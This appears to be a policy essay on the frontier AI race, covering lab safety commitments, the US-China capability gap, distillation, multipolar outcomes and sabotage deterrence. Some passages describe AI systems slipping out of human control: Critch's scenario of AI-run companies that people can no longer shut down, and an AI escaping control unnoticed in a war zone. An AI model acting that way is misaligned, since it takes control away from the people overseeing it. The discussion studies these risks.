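A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, which suggests that such a model may be near, though METR used a different period for comparison and doesn't attribute the whole speed-up to AI. The first promise would rarely apply in a race as close as the one in 2026, when OpenAI could match Anthropic's best public model within days, and a single reckless competitor would cancel the second promise.

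Anthropic had loosened smaller commitments earlier. In October 2024, it doubled the maximum time between comprehensive risk assessments from three months to six, saying that three months left too little time for thorough work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that such theft added little to the dangers the safeguards covered. Both reasons were plausible, but Anthropic was loosening rules that it had to follow itself.

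OpenAI seems to have quietly dropped its promise to step aside for a safer project. The company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had cited the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as protection against a dangerous pursuit of profit. In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) left the promise out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI still had the old charter on its website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

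In its new principles, OpenAI does anticipate working with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This cooperation could involve more labs than the old promise did, but no stated condition would trigger it, and OpenAI doesn't commit to stop competing.

OpenAI can also give a reason for wanting several competitors. Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold alone, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Helping one safe project win could create that concentration. But this defense of taking part differs from the careful-lab argument, because a lab can help prevent a monopoly without being any safer than its rivals.

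### Sacrifices and their critics

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied with nine sacrifices the company had made for safety. The largest may have been holding back its Mythos-class models. Anthropic had them in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better protection against their use for hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

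That delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales. It is weaker evidence that the company will slow its research, since a lab can keep using an unreleased model internally. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November Anthropic also disclosed a delay in training.

Amodei's other examples include supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and using biological safeguards so strict that competitors advertise against them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions had downsides for Anthropic, but thinks that other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several cases.

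Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business decisions and notes that they came before his call to slow down. They are ordinary for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but they could also make its rivals hurry.

Calvin also criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. By the end of November, he was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. Public criticism may therefore partly replace the restraint that binding promises no longer provide, at least while the company still cares what its critics think.

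A lab with good intentions isn't necessarily safer. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That is reassuring about the models METR considered, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could control a superintelligence, or do so better than Google. Häggström worries that Amodei's desire to press ahead comes more from glory and ambition than from money, and that intelligence doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning. A comparison of several labs by outside reviewers would be more convincing than any lab's assessment of itself.

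### Whether new labs speed up the race

In an earlier podcast interview, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organizations'. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes this as part of a pattern in which labs warn about AI and then release stronger models. Amodei now says he has learned repeatedly that the race to the top works far better when a lab is at the frontier. His reasoning may have improved with experience, but the change also removed a limit on how much Anthropic would push its rivals.

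Anthropic's models didn't hold the public record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, which suggests the company wasn't setting the pace for most of that period. It could still have pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster by taking their customers. Since June, it has set the record at least twice, so the case that it speeds up the field is now stronger.

OpenAI's effect is easier to see, because ChatGPT put Google behind. But without OpenAI, another company might have done the same a year later, and there is no way to find out.

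In Gan's model, going from two racing labs to three raises the risk of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. The third lab is like the other two, so this figure leaves out any benefit from a more careful lab. A careful lab would still have to improve its rivals' behavior a great deal to offset an increase that large.

### Leaving now

Someone can think founding another lab was a mistake and still want that lab to stay in the race. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its discoveries wouldn't disappear, and its researchers and computing capacity could go to its rivals. Leaving now would undo only part of any acceleration the company has caused.

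In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that careful labs should not be required to stop alone when they expect the race to continue without them. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the careful labs to pause together just before superintelligence and spend their lead on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI. They would release their own system at the last moment before a less careful company could overtake them. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can stop the race.

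The plan requires a lead long enough for a pause to reduce the risk substantially. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Even if AI helped researchers remove 80% of the remaining risk each year, they would remove only 13% in a month. However, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest company that would refuse to pause, so persuading a close rival to join the pause could gain more time than beating it.

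In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible "to change the circumstances". A lab that says competition leaves it no choice should therefore be trying hard to limit that competition. By that standard, Amodei's proposals for pacing and regulation count in Anthropic's favor.

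Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause promise, that rivals could carry on without it, would make it hard to stop in that case too. He hasn't said what evidence would change his mind or who else could decide that it was time to stop.

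## Placing Chinese and smaller labs

One of Amodei's reasons for not stopping is that authoritarian states, above all China, must not build AI first. The strength of this reason depends on how close Chinese labs are and whether they are trying to build AGI at all.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model to top Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American. In data through about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result with its own benchmarks in April 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the best American models.

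Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that they had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The best American model led by only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A small difference in score can take months to make up, so this doesn't rule out a gap like the one Epoch found. But Stanford and Epoch disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led, because they score models differently.

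Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, trails American models depend heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), compares them on two indexes. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to tasks for AI agents and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 does very well. Epoch's index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and combines many benchmarks into one score. Preliminary results on that index put Kimi K3 about five months behind, partly because it did worse at advanced mathematics than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

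These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The lead that matters for the race is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today, which can be much longer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected users on April 7, 2026, had an estimated score of 161 on Epoch's index, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3. If Chinese models keep improving at their recent rate, they will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, according to scaling01's calculations.

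Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models show a similar difference. In the first five months of 2026, these models were four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. But they scored eight points lower on average, and a follower improving at the frontier's usual 14 points a year would need about seven months to gain eight points.

| What the estimate compares | Measure | Gap |
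|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch's index, looking back | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks, looking back | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 and the US frontier, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index, looking back | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 and the US frontier, July 2026 | Epoch's index, looking back | 4.4–5.3 months |
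| Mythos Preview and future Chinese models | Epoch's index, looking forward | 8.7–14.4 months |

Release dates also understate the lead, because labs use some models internally first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, so counting from then would add six weeks to the last row. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the gap at under two months between released models, but at about six months after allowing for Mythos. Noahpinion, an economics blog, similarly notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, but that the original Mythos had finished training in January.

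Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). That range is closer to an upper limit than an average, so it is consistent with a typical gap of about seven months. The excitement over Kimi K3 seems to have been premature, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

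### Chips, money and know-how

Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones, partly because US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. According to The Decoder, it cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs can use more than those percentages suggest, because some of them get smuggled American chips or use data centers abroad. They also have less money. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, by Stanford's count, which leaves out government funding.

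Labs with so few chips are only months behind, partly because followers can use published research and learn from the leaders' successes. China has plenty of people to do both. Chinese researchers produce 23.2% of the world's AI publications, and far fewer AI specialists now move to the United States than a few years ago. Kimi K3's results are also partly due to its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which scaling01 thinks is nearly twice as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so beating Opus on some tests is less impressive than it looks.

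Chips could matter much more once AI does most AI research. In Cotra's model of research, software progress depends equally on labor and on computing for experiments. When AI supplies the labor, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so its software would improve a tenth as fast. The follower could make up some of the difference by copying the leader, but to keep up it would have to copy much faster than it does now. This is the best argument for export controls, and it applies even if the controls have done little to widen the gap so far.

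Washington announced further restrictions on November 16, and Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls, according to Mowshowitz. Critics doubt that so much depends on who wins the race. Anthropic's paper describes two possible futures, a commanding American lead and a close race that results in "authoritarian AI leadership". ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why energy and manufacturing would stop mattering. China is strong in both, and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Even if Anthropic is right about the value of a large lead, a close race isn't a Chinese victory.

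### The argument over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is a cheaper way to get some of the benefit of American computing power. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into mainstream industry. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them, which gave them 10,750 examples for further training Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to labs that are short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

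A model trained by distillation doesn't acquire all of the stronger model's abilities, and its developers still need a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict building competitors with their models' output. Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fake accounts to collect that output.

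Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter at private talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese labs. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American labs have an interest in the first view. In July, Anthropic cited unauthorized distillation when it urged the government to tighten export controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth,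 2026).

The public evidence fits either view. Since the fall of 2025, the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index. That could be because they began distilling American models on a large scale, or because they concentrated on the abilities that popular benchmarks test. Training the same model with and without answers from American models would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

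Americans borrow from China as well. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. They don't need fake accounts, because the Chinese companies published the models for anyone to use.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also named AGI as his company's goal.

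Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy. The national AI Plus program promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices. Official support for distillation fits this aim, because small, cheap models are often good enough for a factory. Chan adds that the military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defense and attack, so its wide use would not necessarily be peaceful.

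A government set on reaching AGI first would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two labs. Spreading AI through the economy takes chips away from that effort, since every factory and hospital that uses a model needs chips to run it. China's published plans can't rule out a secret project, however, and its government could change its mind. Some Chinese companies already want to build AGI and know how to train models close to the frontier.

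Those companies have much less money of their own to spend on the race. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. But Chinese investors are also betting on enormous growth. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but it would have to double nine more times to come close to that valuation.

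It is fairly clear that some Chinese companies are racing to AGI, but much less clear that the Chinese state is. This matters because people who argue for racing often assume that China will build AGI as fast as it can whatever Americans do. In the RAND model, a smaller danger is enough to justify holding back if a country thinks its rival may hold back too. An all-out American effort could also give Chinese leaders a reason to start racing.

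### The slowdown as seen from China

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, concluded that the American executives' real motive was to stay dominant. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leaders wanted to turn a temporary lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Safety tests and audits would cost a newcomer proportionally more than an established lab.

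The newspaper's evidence is mostly about timing and spending. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing, and the company had recently signed deals with three suppliers for computing power worth at least $180 billion. Fudan University (2026) had noted a similar coincidence in June, when Anthropic called for labs to slow down or pause days after reportedly filing for its listing. In the US, David Sacks, a former White House AI official, voiced a similar suspicion when he called the September proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an industry writing rules in its own favor.

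The Global Times has its own reasons to defend Chinese companies, but its complaint has some merit. Amodei wants China to accept limits on the pace of AI while the United States keeps its export controls. A country that is behind and accepted both might never catch up, even if the limits made everyone safer.

That doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger, or insincere. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice when American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. But its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and its other safety measures. A Chinese skeptic could reasonably reply that caution has so far cost Anthropic's owners very little.

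### What smaller labs can do

Smaller American and European companies, like China's labs, are behind the leaders and have to find a way to compete without the money to build the largest models.

**Following closely.** A fast follower, such as Moonshot, waits for others to show what works, then offers something similar for less. Its chance of reaching AGI first depends on the measure. On scaling01's trends, Chinese models pass American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on Epoch's. Even a follower with no chance of winning can make the leaders hurry. In the summer of 2022, by Amodei's account, Anthropic held back a powerful model because of the risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and got all the attention, as Futurism recounts. That experience will make it harder for a lab to hold back the next time a rival is close. Followers may also test safety less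 thoroughly, as scaling01 believes Chinese labs do.

**Giving models away.** A lab that can't charge frontier prices may gain more from publishing its model. Outside developers improve it and build products around it, and a company such as Alibaba can sell them the computing power to run it. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the platform's spring 2026 report, and people have made more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Publishing a model can win a company a lot of influence, but not a decisive strategic advantage, since its rivals can download the same model. It still puts pressure on the leading labs, which have to stay ahead of models that customers can get almost free.

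Open-weight models also spread dangerous abilities most widely, because users can remove the safeguards. The delay before open models match closed ones therefore gives everyone else time to prepare. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% at turning software flaws into working attacks, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If developers release the weights of models this capable within months of the leaders, software maintainers will have only those months to fix the flaws such models can find.

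The same openness benefits researchers, who can study the models without a lab's permission, and small businesses, which can run them on their own computers. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible US restrictions on Chinese open models, according to the Global Times.

**Specializing.** A company can aim to be the best at one kind of work. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has announced its own model with 1.5 trillion parameters, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan has helped train a small model to coordinate programming agents. Specializing can win profitable markets, but it is unlikely to lead to AGI, and it puts little pressure on the leaders outside the specialist's field. The danger depends on the field. A model that is excellent at designing viruses could be a threat even if it could do nothing else. A specialized model could also speed up research at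 any lab that used it. Kimi K3 is among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which could let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

**Trying a different method.** Some newcomers think the leading labs are using the wrong method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, which works on models that learn how the physical world behaves instead of concentrating on language. Companies like these have a small chance of overtaking everyone, but until one succeeds, they give the leaders little reason to hurry. A breakthrough could then spread very fast. If the new method needed much less computing power, export controls would do little to contain it, and governments that watched only the largest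 data centers might get no warning.

scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete at the frontier but has shown no serious interest in doing so. Its best-known lab, Mistral, mainly supplies open-weight and business models. The Netherlands and Taiwan probably have more influence on the race than any European lab, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips.

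### What a follower costs the leader

A follower can greatly reduce the value of winning without taking the lead. Suppose the first lab to build AGI earns $500 billion a year until a rival matches it, and $50 billion a year afterward because competition lowers prices. With a two-year lead, it earns $1.15 trillion in the first five years. With a seven-month lead, it earns about $513 billion. The shorter lead cuts the leader's earnings by more than half, even if most of that money goes to customers and the follower makes no profit.

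It also limits what a careful winner can achieve. If a less careful lab builds its own AGI seven months later, the first lab's precautions will have protected the world for only those seven months, unless the first lab persuades the second to adopt them or finds a way to defend against the second lab's mistakes.

If all the American labs paused together, they could stay ahead only by resuming before Chinese labs caught up. If safety research removed 20% of the remaining risk each year, seven months of it would remove 12%. At 80% a year, it would remove 61%. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a delay of a few weeks or months, but the lead is too short for the many years of work that Lifland thinks are necessary.

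American labs could also slow down without stopping. How much of their lead they would lose depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying them. Suppose a Chinese lab is eight months behind the leader and the gap is currently steady. Copying helps the Chinese lab more when it is further behind, because there is more to copy. The table shows the gap after the leader has worked at half speed for a year, measured in months of progress at today's pace.

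| Share of the follower's progress that now comes from copying | Gap if copying continues | Gap if copying ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 3.8 months | 8 months |

If copying provides half of the follower's progress, a leader that prevented it could work at half speed for a year and keep its entire eight-month lead. If copying provides none, the leader would lose six months of that lead even if it stopped distillation. The dispute between Washington and the people who know the Chinese developers is therefore partly about how much of their lead American labs would lose by slowing down. But copying in this example includes learning from published research and from seeing which products succeed, which closing fake accounts would not prevent.

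## Valuing outcomes in which several powers have AGI

Followers are only months behind the leader, so the race could easily end with several powers holding AGI and none of them dominant. Who those powers are partly determines whether that would be better than a single winner. People use "multipolar" for at least three situations, and an argument that works for one often fails for the others.

### Companies, states or AI systems

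If the labs' leads stay as short as they have been, several companies under one government are likely to have AGI. No company could dominate the others, but their government could regulate, tax or seize all of them. Customers could choose among five American companies with AGI, but China might see those companies as a single winner.

Several rival states could have AGI, rather than just one. A state that gets AGI late can still be safe if the gap is too small for the leader to defeat it. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of AI progress. A country with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one only slightly behind.

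Suppose domination takes five years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the follower speeds up as soon as it reaches the leader's present level. To dominate before then, a leader seven months ahead would have to progress almost nine times as fast as it does now, and a leader one month ahead 60 times as fast. A modest speed-up would therefore leave several powers rather than one, and so would theft. The paper rates AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three out of five, and only level five can stop a determined operation by a powerful state.

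AI systems could also hold much of the power themselves, running companies and public services with little human direction. This becomes more likely once a model can do a manager's job, because anyone with enough chips can then run thousands of copies. It could happen whether companies or states hold AGI. Two democracies, for example, might keep each other in check while both hand more decisions to AI.

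Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives much more space to outcomes with a single winner than to multipolar ones. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to the book, cautions that this doesn't reflect a consensus, and names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest defender of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. Even a very fast speed-up might not produce a winner. It would also raise the chance that the leader lost control of its AI, in which case no state would win.

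### Why several powers might be better

The main attraction of several powers having AGI is that nobody could easily seize control of everything. A company or government that tried would face others with AI about as good as its own, which they could use to detect the plan and resist it. A single winner would have no such opponents, so everyone else would depend on its intentions and those of whoever led it next.

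An example with invented numbers shows what this protection is worth. Suppose any power that holds AGI has a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny. With a single winner, there is a 20% chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With five independent powers of equal size, that chance drops to 0.03%, but the chance that at least one of them becomes a tyranny rises to 67%. On average, a fifth of the world's people live under tyranny in both cases, so having several powers only makes it less likely that everyone does. That is still valuable, because people living under tyranny can flee to a free country or get help from one.

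The balance protects the powers from one another. It does much less for their citizens, since two dictatorships could balance each other for centuries.

Several powers can also correct one another's errors. If one country gives AI too much authority over its courts and regrets it, the others can learn from the mistake, whereas a single winner would make the same mistake everywhere at once. But this works only if the powers make different mistakes. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, warns that AI agents built on the same model can fail together, and that their shared mistake can look like agreement. Distillation may increase this risk by making different companies' models more alike.

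People also have to survive a mistake to learn from it. If each of five powers had an independent 3% chance of causing human extinction, the total risk would be about 14%.

Competition would also spread the gains. In the earlier example of office work, customers saved nearly twice as much when four labs cut prices close to cost as when one lab had no close rival. These savings help people who have money to spend, and most people get that money from wages.

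### What cheap digital workers would do to wages

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what happens when companies can quickly and cheaply copy digital workers that do everything people do. An employer won't pay a person more than a digital worker costs for the same work. Companies will keep adding copies until each earns little more than it costs to run, and human wages will fall to the same level.

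That level could be too low to live on. If costs keep falling as fast as Epoch AI measured, work that costs $30 an hour to do with AI today would cost about 18 cents an hour in two years. Someone who matched that price would earn $1.42 for an eight-hour day.

Total income would then be very large, and nearly all of it would go to the owners of capital, which would include the AI itself. A person with a modest number of shares might become very rich, while someone with only labor to sell would depend on charity or the state. The reading guide includes a proposal for governments to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18 and restrict how soon they can sell it.

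Population growth could exhaust even an enormous fortune. If every new AI received a share of a common fund, the AIs that copied themselves most would soon outnumber the rest. A fund that could support a billion times the starting population would last for 30 doublings, or two and a half years if the population doubled every month. Requiring whoever makes a copy to pay for it would prevent this. A single world power could enforce that rule everywhere, but among rivals, a country that limited copying might soon have fewer digital workers and soldiers than one that didn't.

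The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees with the premise because he expects smart machines to keep complementing people. He points out that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. So far the evidence supports him, since machines have raised wages over the long run. But gains from trade guarantee only that people will have something to sell, not that they will earn enough to buy food. Horses, for example, worked alongside machines for a long time but were replaced when engines became cheaper than keeping a horse.

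A single winner would replace workers too, but a dominant government could tax the owners of AI and share the money if it wanted to. Governments competing for AI companies might be afraid to tax them, because the companies could move to a country with lower taxes.

### Losing control without a villain

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how competition could take control away from people without anyone intending it. In one story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that companies still relying on human managers fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm.

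People eventually realize that the companies' goals don't include keeping humanity alive. By then they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story twice, first with software engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and then with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In the second retelling, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way, and Critch concludes that aligning or closing one company might not help, because competitive pressure would lead another to take its place.

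One objection to Critch's story is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and compete just as well. Its owners could spend their profits on whatever they valued, including clean air. The story holds only if human control puts a company at a disadvantage, perhaps because its AI must wait for people to approve decisions.

The supervised company's share of business depends heavily on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and the one without human supervision grows by 30% a year. If supervision reduces the other's growth to 25%, the supervised company still has 31% of their combined business after 20 years. If supervision reduces its growth to 15%, it has only 8%. Nobody knows how much supervision would slow the growth of companies run by AGI. A government could remove the disadvantage by making every company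 accept supervision, but it would also have to get other countries to agree or keep their unsupervised companies out of its market.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to governments and culture. They argue that institutions serve people largely because institutions need them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced people in all these roles, people might still vote and shop, but institutions would have much less reason to respond to them.

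The best evidence for this comes from states that get most of their money from oil or other natural resources. These governments depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to have less political influence. AI profits could have the same effect. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still needed people to run and defend the country, and a government with AGI might not.

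Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people keep getting richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Neither requires an AI to seize power or disobey instructions.

Obvious remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI companies to give every citizen an income would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

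Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also worries about the end of this mutual dependence. He thinks the owners of AI might have little reason to keep paying for public education or a basic income. But he fears too little competition rather than too much, and recommends competition policy to stop a few companies from absorbing much of the world economy. Splitting up a dominant AI company would address his concern by spreading ownership, but it could increase the pressure to automate that worries Critch. Having many owners who are all bound by the same rules would reduce both dangers.

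*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. This assumption is a serious weakness because if AI put most people out of work, strikes, elections or an economic crisis could stop the process long before people had lost all influence. But people would have to act while they still had some influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could eventually help governments predict and suppress protests.

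### War and access to weapons

AI might make it harder for rival states to judge who would win a war, because they can't count the abilities of each other's AI the way they can count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that both sides might therefore enter a war expecting to win it. Fear of a surprise attack could also lead governments to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, designed to automate launch decisions, is a precedent. But AI could also reduce the danger by monitoring arms control agreements and helping leaders avoid miscalculations.

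If a single power wins, the risk of war is highest while others can still try to stop it from winning, whereas if several powers have AGI, the risk recurs every year. A 0.5% yearly chance of a major nuclear war adds up to 39% over a century. Reducing the yearly chance to 0.1% lowers the total to about 10%.

Smaller wars could also make accidents with AI worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that outsiders can see little of what happens in a war zone. They might not notice that an AI system had escaped human control, or might blame the damage on a human enemy.

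A world where five states control AGI is very different from one where anyone can download it, because the danger from new weapons depends heavily on how many people can make them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the possible threats. If each government or group able to build such a weapon had a 0.1% chance of using it in any year, the chance that at least one would use it is 0.5% a year with five governments and 63% with 1,000 groups. Governments also have cities and territory that an enemy could attack in return, whereas a small terrorist group may have nothing to lose.

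### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears losing the race could try to stop the leader instead of catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, who call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, destroy data centers. If every state knew its rivals could do this, none would have much reason to start an all-out race to superintelligence.

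Under MAIM, a country stops a dangerous project before it is finished, rather than threatening to punish an attack afterward, as in nuclear deterrence. The threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

States have sabotaged weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which neither of those targets had.

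Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* considers a scenario in which China tries to stop an American project, and breaks the prediction into three steps. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
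| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

Delaney is more open to the idea than that total suggests, and he thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong. His main doubt about the second step is whether a government would be willing to start.

### Detection, escalation and red lines

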